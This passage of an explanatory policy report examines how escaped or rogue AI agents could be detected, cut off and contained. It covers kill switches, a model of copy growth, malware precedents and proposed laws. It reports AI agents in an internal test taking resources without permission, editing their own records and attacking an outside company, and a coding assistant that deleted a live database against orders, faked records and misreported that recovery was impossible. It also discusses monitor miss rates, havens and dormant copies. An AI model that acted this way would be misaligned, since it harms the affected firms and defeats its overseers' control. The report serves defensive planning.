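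An AI used to analyse an attack may be unreliable. The outside investigators of the July incident relied on a model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had deceived them. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. An ordinary company can reduce this problem by using a different developer's model, though it would still need people to check the important findings.

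Kutscher recommends that defenders look for unusual behaviour instead of relying on lists of known malicious files and addresses, because attackers now change these quickly. This advice applies especially to AI intruders. An agent can write new tools for each target, so a list made after one attack may not help with the next, but the agent still has to log in, move data and use processors.

### Proposed warning signs

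Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a more general warning system. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and borrow the method that intelligence agencies used during the Cold War to watch for missile launches and troop movements. Analysts first agree on what a threat would look like, then record each time they observe one of those signs. The report lists seven:

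- scheming, or secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to cooperate;
- manipulation of people or of other AI systems;
- deception;
- self-preservation;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations;
- gradual loss of good behaviour over time.

Resource acquisition is the most useful sign for an organisation that wants to find a copy of the AI on its own machines. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say it shows up as unusual requests to software services, unexpected network connections, odd requests for permissions and attempts to move data out. Ordinary security tools already record most of these. The other signs mostly require access to the model's reasoning or knowledge of how it behaved in tests, which the owner of a hijacked server wouldn't have.

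Deception can hide an AI's actions even where the logs are complete. In 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 false user records to cover the loss and told its user that the data could not be restored, which delayed the recovery. One paper describes this as an elementary form of self-preservation, but it could equally be an attempt to make a failed task look finished. Although the user discovered the deception, the case shows that people who ask an agent what happened, instead of checking for themselves, may lose time.

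The report also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of the signs. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, people can no longer correct the system, and it is causing large-scale harm.

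The scale dates from February 2026, and the July attack doesn't fit neatly into any one level. The agents were taking part in an internal test, which points to Level 1, but they also acquired resources without permission, altered some of their own records and harmed an outside company, which is closer to Level 4. The levels combine how common the behaviour is with how serious it is, so a single severe incident can qualify for several. Any company or government that ties its emergency plans to such a scale would have to decide beforehand whether frequency or severity should trigger a response.

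## Cutting off computers, accounts and networks

A running copy of a model needs processors, electricity, usually a network connection, and money if it rents its machine. A person or company controls each of these and can withdraw it without knowing how the model works. But as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out, a system that runs across many computers cannot be shut off at a single point. Several organisations would have to act, and most can cut off only their own part.

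### Who can cut what

The speeds in this table are rough, and they start when someone decides to act. Finding the right target often takes much longer.

| Who | What they can cut | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Agents, customer accounts, a whole model | Minutes | Everything that runs on the developer's own service | Lost research, or lost service for customers |
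| Cloud company | Rented machines and accounts | Minutes | Its own data centres | A hijacked customer's business may stop too |
| Network operator or domain registry | Connections, addresses, domain names | Minutes to about a day | Its own subscribers, or one domain name everywhere | Other users of the same address or domain lose access |
| Payment company | Cards and accounts | Minutes to block, up to a billing period to take effect | Copies that pay for their compute | Wrongly blocked customers can't pay their bills |
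| Owner of the machine | Network cable, power | Minutes | One machine or site | Lost work, and sometimes lost evidence |
| Government | Whatever it can order the others to cut | Hours to months | Mostly companies within its territory | Depends on the order |

A cloud company can switch off a machine without seeing what runs on it, but it has to decide whether the customer is the culprit or a victim. If an intruder has hijacked a business's account, suspending the account also takes down the business's website. Deleting only the suspicious machines does less harm, but the intruder can start new ones until someone cancels the stolen credential.

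Some companies sell tools that can stop AI agents more selectively. Axios describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that this works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the tool manages, but an agent that has found a password elsewhere may still be able to use it.

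Network operators are most useful against hijacked machines that take orders from a model running elsewhere, because those machines do nothing once they lose contact with it. A machine that holds the model's weights can keep working offline, although it can't spread or earn money. Payment companies can act only against copies that pay for their compute, and blocking a card may have no effect until the next bill. Blocking payment would quickly disrupt a large model on rented computers, though, because renting enough of them to run a trillion-weight model costs tens of thousands of dollars a month.

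The owner of the hardware can cut off an AI most reliably. Disconnecting the network first is usually better than pulling the power, because investigators can then examine the machine's memory. A copy of the AI saved on disk may also restart with the machine unless the owner wipes the disk.

Governments mostly act through the others. Rep. Ted Lieu's office claims in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the US Department of Commerce had to use an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking skills. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make developers take general-purpose models off sale in the EU, according to The Next Web (2026). Both powers rely on a developer that obeys the law and still controls its model, so they have no direct effect on a copy that runs on stolen hardware.

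### Ten days of banning accounts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* gives the clearest measured case of a developer cutting off hackers. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an espionage operation that used its models, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group broke into a handful of its about 30 targets, which Anthropic lists as large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

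Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. A company can ban an account almost immediately after identifying it, so the ten days mostly reflect how long the investigation took.

The bans cut the hackers off from Anthropic's models, but the notifications mattered because a ban doesn't close a backdoor in a victim's network or recover stolen files. The hackers could also have continued with another company's model or an open-weight one. Bans would do more damage to an AI system running through hijacked customer accounts, because losing every account would stop the model itself. It could keep running only by opening or stealing new accounts faster than the developer found them.

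### The race between copying and removal

The same race decides whether a population of copies on other people's machines grows. Suppose each copy makes λ new copies a day on average, and defenders remove copies at a rate of μ a day, so that a copy lasts 1/μ days on average. After t days, a population that started with N₀ copies has

N(t) = N₀ · e^((λ − μ)t)

The ratio λ/μ is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before someone removes it. The population grows if this ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same kind of ratio to tell whether an infection will spread.

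The values in the next table are illustrative because nobody has measured λ or μ for an AI system in the wild. In every row, each copy makes 0.2 new copies a day, or one every five days.

| Average life of a copy | μ per day | λ/μ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.05 | 4 | Doubles every 4.6 days |
| 10 days | 0.10 | 2 | Doubles every 6.9 days |
| 5 days | 0.20 | 1 | Stays level |
| 4 days | 0.25 | 0.8 | Halves every 13.9 days |
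| 2 days | 0.50 | 0.4 | Halves every 2.3 days |

Defenders don't have to find every copy quickly. At this rate of copying, the population shrinks if they cut the average life of a copy from ten days to four. But delays let it grow: if copies last ten days on average, the population would grow 2.7-fold in the ten days that Anthropic spent responding to GTG-1002.

The University of Toronto's experimental worm went from one copy to about 21 in a week, a λ of about 0.44. To stop that growth, defenders would have had to remove the average copy within 2.3 days. λ would probably be much lower on a real network, because the test network had planted flaws and no defenders. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days. If defenders removed copies at a steady rate with that median, the average copy would last about 20 days, and the population would grow if each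 copy made more than one new copy in that time.

Luck matters most at the start. When λ/μ is 2, a population that begins with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, because someone may remove the copy before it makes another. With ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A response that would work against the first copy may therefore fail two weeks later, even if the copies are no more capable.

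### Mass removal and safe havens

The formula assumes that defenders remove copies one at a time and that every copy faces the same risk. Real takedowns violate the first assumption. If a thousand copies depend on one stolen cloud account, cancelling the account removes them all at once, whatever λ is.

A takedown that misses some copies only delays the population's growth. With a doubling time of 6.9 days, removing 90% of the copies sets the population back 23 days, and removing 99% sets it back 46. If nothing else changes, the remaining copies rebuild the population in that time. But they die out if the takedown also fixes the flaw they were using, or if defenders learn from it how to find copies within four days. A lasting change in λ or μ therefore matters more than the size of the takedown.

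The second assumption fails if some copies run where nobody will remove them. Such a haven could be a forgotten server, a cloud company that ignores complaints, or a country that refuses to cooperate. Suppose ten copies run in a haven, and each makes 0.2 new copies a day on machines outside it. Outside, copies also make 0.2 new copies a day but last only four days, so without the haven they would die out. With it, the number outside settles where removals equal arrivals:

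0.25 · N = 0.2 · N + 0.2 · 10, which gives N = 40

If defenders remove all forty, the haven replaces half of them in about two weeks. To end the outbreak, defenders have to reach the haven, cut it off from everyone else, or make other machines so hard to enter that its copies can't spread to them.

λ is unlikely to stay constant either. It falls as a population runs out of reachable machines with suitable GPUs and as owners repair flaws. It rises if the copies learn from one another or find a new flaw.

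### Emotet and Conficker

Defenders have raced to cut off human-made malware many times. Emotet spread mainly through email attachments, and its operators sold other gangs access to the infected computers. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police from eight countries took over the several hundred servers that controlled the network. They then used Emotet's update system to send infected machines a program that removed the malware on 25 April.

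Emotet returned in November 2021, roughly ten months after police seized its servers, even though the takedown was about as complete as they get. Its operators rebuilt it with help from TrickBot, another criminal network, which installed new copies of Emotet on computers it already controlled. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines. That was less than a tenth of the earlier total, though the two counts cover different periods and use different methods.

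The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. It infected millions of computers. Each infected machine generated 250 domain names a day and tried to contact them for instructions, so the worm's makers needed to register only one. A coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, registered or blocked the names first. In 2009, the makers released a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than a hundred national and other domain endings, and the group had to organise registries around the world to keep up.

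The group largely cut the worm off from its makers, who eventually abandoned it. Cleaning the computers was much harder. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected, six years after defenders took over the channel for sending the worm instructions.

### What carries over to a model that needs GPUs

A swarm of agents that all depend on one hosted model is like the Emotet botnet, which depended on its control servers. In both cases, the infected machines do little harm once defenders cut off their instructions. The swarm is easier to stop in this respect because the model's developer runs the central servers and doesn't need a police raid to get into them.

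Copies that run the model themselves are more like a worm with no central servers. Conficker lasted for years because it used almost none of a computer's resources, so owners had little reason to notice it. But a large language model needs expensive GPUs, whose owners pay for the electricity and often want the processors back, which should raise μ. The need for GPUs also limits λ, because most computers that a worm could enter can't hold the model. However, a machine too weak to run the model could still hold a small control program, which could let surviving copies back in after a takedown.

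An AI could adapt to countermeasures faster than Conficker's makers did. They had to notice each one and write a new version, which gave the Working Group time to prepare, whereas an agent could try a different method on the next machine. Emotet came back because people rebuilt it, but a population of capable agents might rebuild itself. The method that removed Emotet might not work on such agents, because it depended on infected machines accepting a program from a central server. Agents may be easy to fool with false messages, as OpenAI's were in July, but it would be harder to make copies delete themselves if they checked the signatures on their instructions.

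Emotet and Conficker also show that cutting off malware is a different goal from removing it. A million computers still carried Conficker in 2015, but nobody was controlling them. People could likewise keep an escaped AI under control even if some copies remained on disks, as long as those copies couldn't get enough compute to grow.

### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what governments could do if ordinary ways of cutting off an AI failed. Vermeer assumes the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. He considers only options that might have global reach and that the United States might carry out quickly by itself. His mostly pessimistic results therefore don't apply to banning accounts or shutting down one data centre. He thinks that where the targets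 are known, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than the most extreme of these options.

That option is to explode nuclear weapons above the atmosphere. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can damage electronics on the ground. At the peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive more than 75% of the peak. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover between them.

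Buildings weaken the pulse, and windowless metal walls reduce the field about tenfold. Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more exposed, and losing it could stop the AI's processors but would also cripple the people fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable, and it's hard to see how it could be, since it might damage hospitals and power lines more than the data centres it is meant to disable.

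The second option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do so:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. If all of them did this at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns names into numerical addresses. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If they all stopped, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly.
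- **Physical connections.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. A complete disconnection is impossible on any useful timescale, because private links and satellites would remain.

All three would contain an AI without removing it. Copies with their own weights and GPUs could keep running, while a swarm that depended on a distant model would stop. In the growth model, a shutdown lowers λ by blocking the spread, but it could also lower μ, because the people hunting for copies use the internet too. A shutdown would also disrupt finance, emergency services and industrial controls.

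Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. He describes two types of tool. "Digital vermin" would spread through computers and use up processing power to deny it to the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. In the growth model, vermin would lower λ and a hunter would raise μ. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal compute machine by machine.

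Both tools would have to break into computers and spread across them, which would repeat the original problem. A kill switch could stop the vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Restrictions that keep a hunter under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

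### A rehearsal with the wrong suspect

RAND also tested how officials might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

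The participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, so guessing wrong in the first week could have kept them from responding well in the second. Attribution was also slow in the real July attack. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents only a week after Hugging Face had expelled them.

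Participants did find measures that made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they didn't know which systems were most at risk, which ones the government could shut down separately, or what a shutdown would do to the economy. They thought the government had a poor ability to shut down machines such as robots and infrastructure controls. It would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of them abroad. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches built into the machines, in case an attacker had control of the software.

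The scenario began with the agents already spread throughout the world's digital systems, and many participants thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about whether agents could spread that far. It is better evidence about how unprepared officials would be, although about two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere rather than current or former officials.

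### Costly and impossible recovery

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response plan on a distinction in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which defines loss of control as a situation where regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". When regaining control is extremely costly, responders need a plan to contain the AI, neutralise it and recover. No response plan can help once recovery is impossible, so all the useful work on those cases has to happen beforehand, such as giving people physical power-station switches that no software can override. Such preparation can make recovery possible where it otherwise would not be, though still extremely costly.

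He divides the costly cases by cause. In accidental cases, systems interact too quickly or depend on one another too closely, as in a stock-market crash driven by automated trading. For these, he recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. In adversarial cases, an AI is working against the response, so people should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that it worked.

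Gruetzemacher then ranks incidents by how much infrastructure the response has to disrupt:

| Class | Response to an adversarial AI | Scale of disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Up to one data centre |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network | Significant limits on infrastructure |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic harm accepted to prevent something worse |

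The July attack belongs in Class 0 by scale, since OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped it without disrupting anyone else's infrastructure. A botnet of copies in many countries would probably need Class 1 measures. He warns that these measures assume the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, when it might instead have spread to consumer devices. This is less of a worry for a large model because, as he acknowledges, home devices could store pieces of the weights but would run the model extremely slowly.

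Even after containment, dormant copies of the AI could restart when people reconnect the network, and an AI might plan for this by leaving behind a program that waits for restrictions to ease. Authorities could keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the hardware, but either would be extremely expensive. Gruetzemacher thinks hunter/killer tools would be more useful at this stage than in the first emergency, because these tools can't cut off an AI's infrastructure immediately.

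Whether a shutdown is possible in practice depends partly on how much disruption people will accept. A government might refuse to cut power to a region to stop one botnet, even though it could. Gruetzemacher argues that backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. Most existing plans focus on organisation. For example, Gruetzemacher describes the framework by Somani and colleagues as emphasising readiness and coordination.

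### Automatic shutdown

OpenAI is working on a circuit breaker for its own systems. Axios reports that the company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The Next Web reports that on 2 September OpenAI told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities.

For now, people decide whether to cut off access. OpenAI describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If a breach of a critical boundary is likely, staff are paged and have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem. On the busiest day of the July attack, the agents took about 320 recorded actions an hour, so agents could do considerable damage even if staff respond within the hour. An automatic shutdown could take effect within seconds.

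It would also act on false alarms. Wrongly stopping a training run costs money, and a company whose system stops runs too often will be tempted to make it less sensitive. Monitoring also requires extra compute, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the compute used by the work being monitored, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

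Detection is the harder limit, because an automatic switch can't respond to something the monitors miss. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. According to Axios, the monitors reliably caught only eight of the attacks and never caught 20 of them. Anthropic's figure of 50% caught must therefore count every attack that the monitors caught at least once. The monitors caught the other 12 attacks in some trials and missed them in others, so the average chance of catching an attack in a single trial was between 23% and 47%. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, and an ordinary agent might be easier to catch.

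### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use this ability after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

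The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the next Congress begins in January. If it fails, he will be better placed to try again, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post for that Congress.

A system is covered only if training it cost more than $100 million in compute and the company offering it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A population of copies that doubles every 6.9 days would grow about 4.5-fold in 15 days, though the department could act sooner if it learned of the incident sooner.

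The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill applies to systems offered to outside customers and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack began in a test, and most of its agents ran on an unreleased model. The bill would also not cover other unreleased models, although developers often run them with fewer safeguards.

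Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the approach as a whole. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against intrusions. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His first objection is strong when an attack is fast, because the developer would probably act before a government department could. It is weaker when a developer knows about the problem but doesn't want to lose customers by withdrawing the model.

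A competing bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because the power covers development, it could apply to a model before its release.

### When the weights are already public

None of these laws or procedures can recall published weights. The Kill Switch Act's thresholds would also exclude many open-weight models, because small ones cost far less than $100 million to train and free ones may earn their developers very little.

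In the growth model, published weights act like a haven that defenders can't reach, because even after every running copy is shut down, anyone can download the file and start again. Unlike the haven in the example, a file on a public site doesn't copy itself to new machines, so a person or another agent has to start it. Defenders can prosecute the people who do, fix the flaws the copies exploit and close the accounts they use to rent computers. But they would have to keep doing this for as long as the model was good enough at hacking to be a threat, as they do with ordinary malware.

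A lock built into the processors is the measure that could reach every copy of the AI, wherever the weights came from. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but can't yet withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate to get it into all advanced AI chips. Even then, a copy could run on a hijacked server under the owner's licence until someone noticed and revoked the licence. The millions of data-centre GPUs already in use would also lack such a lock unless their makers could add one.
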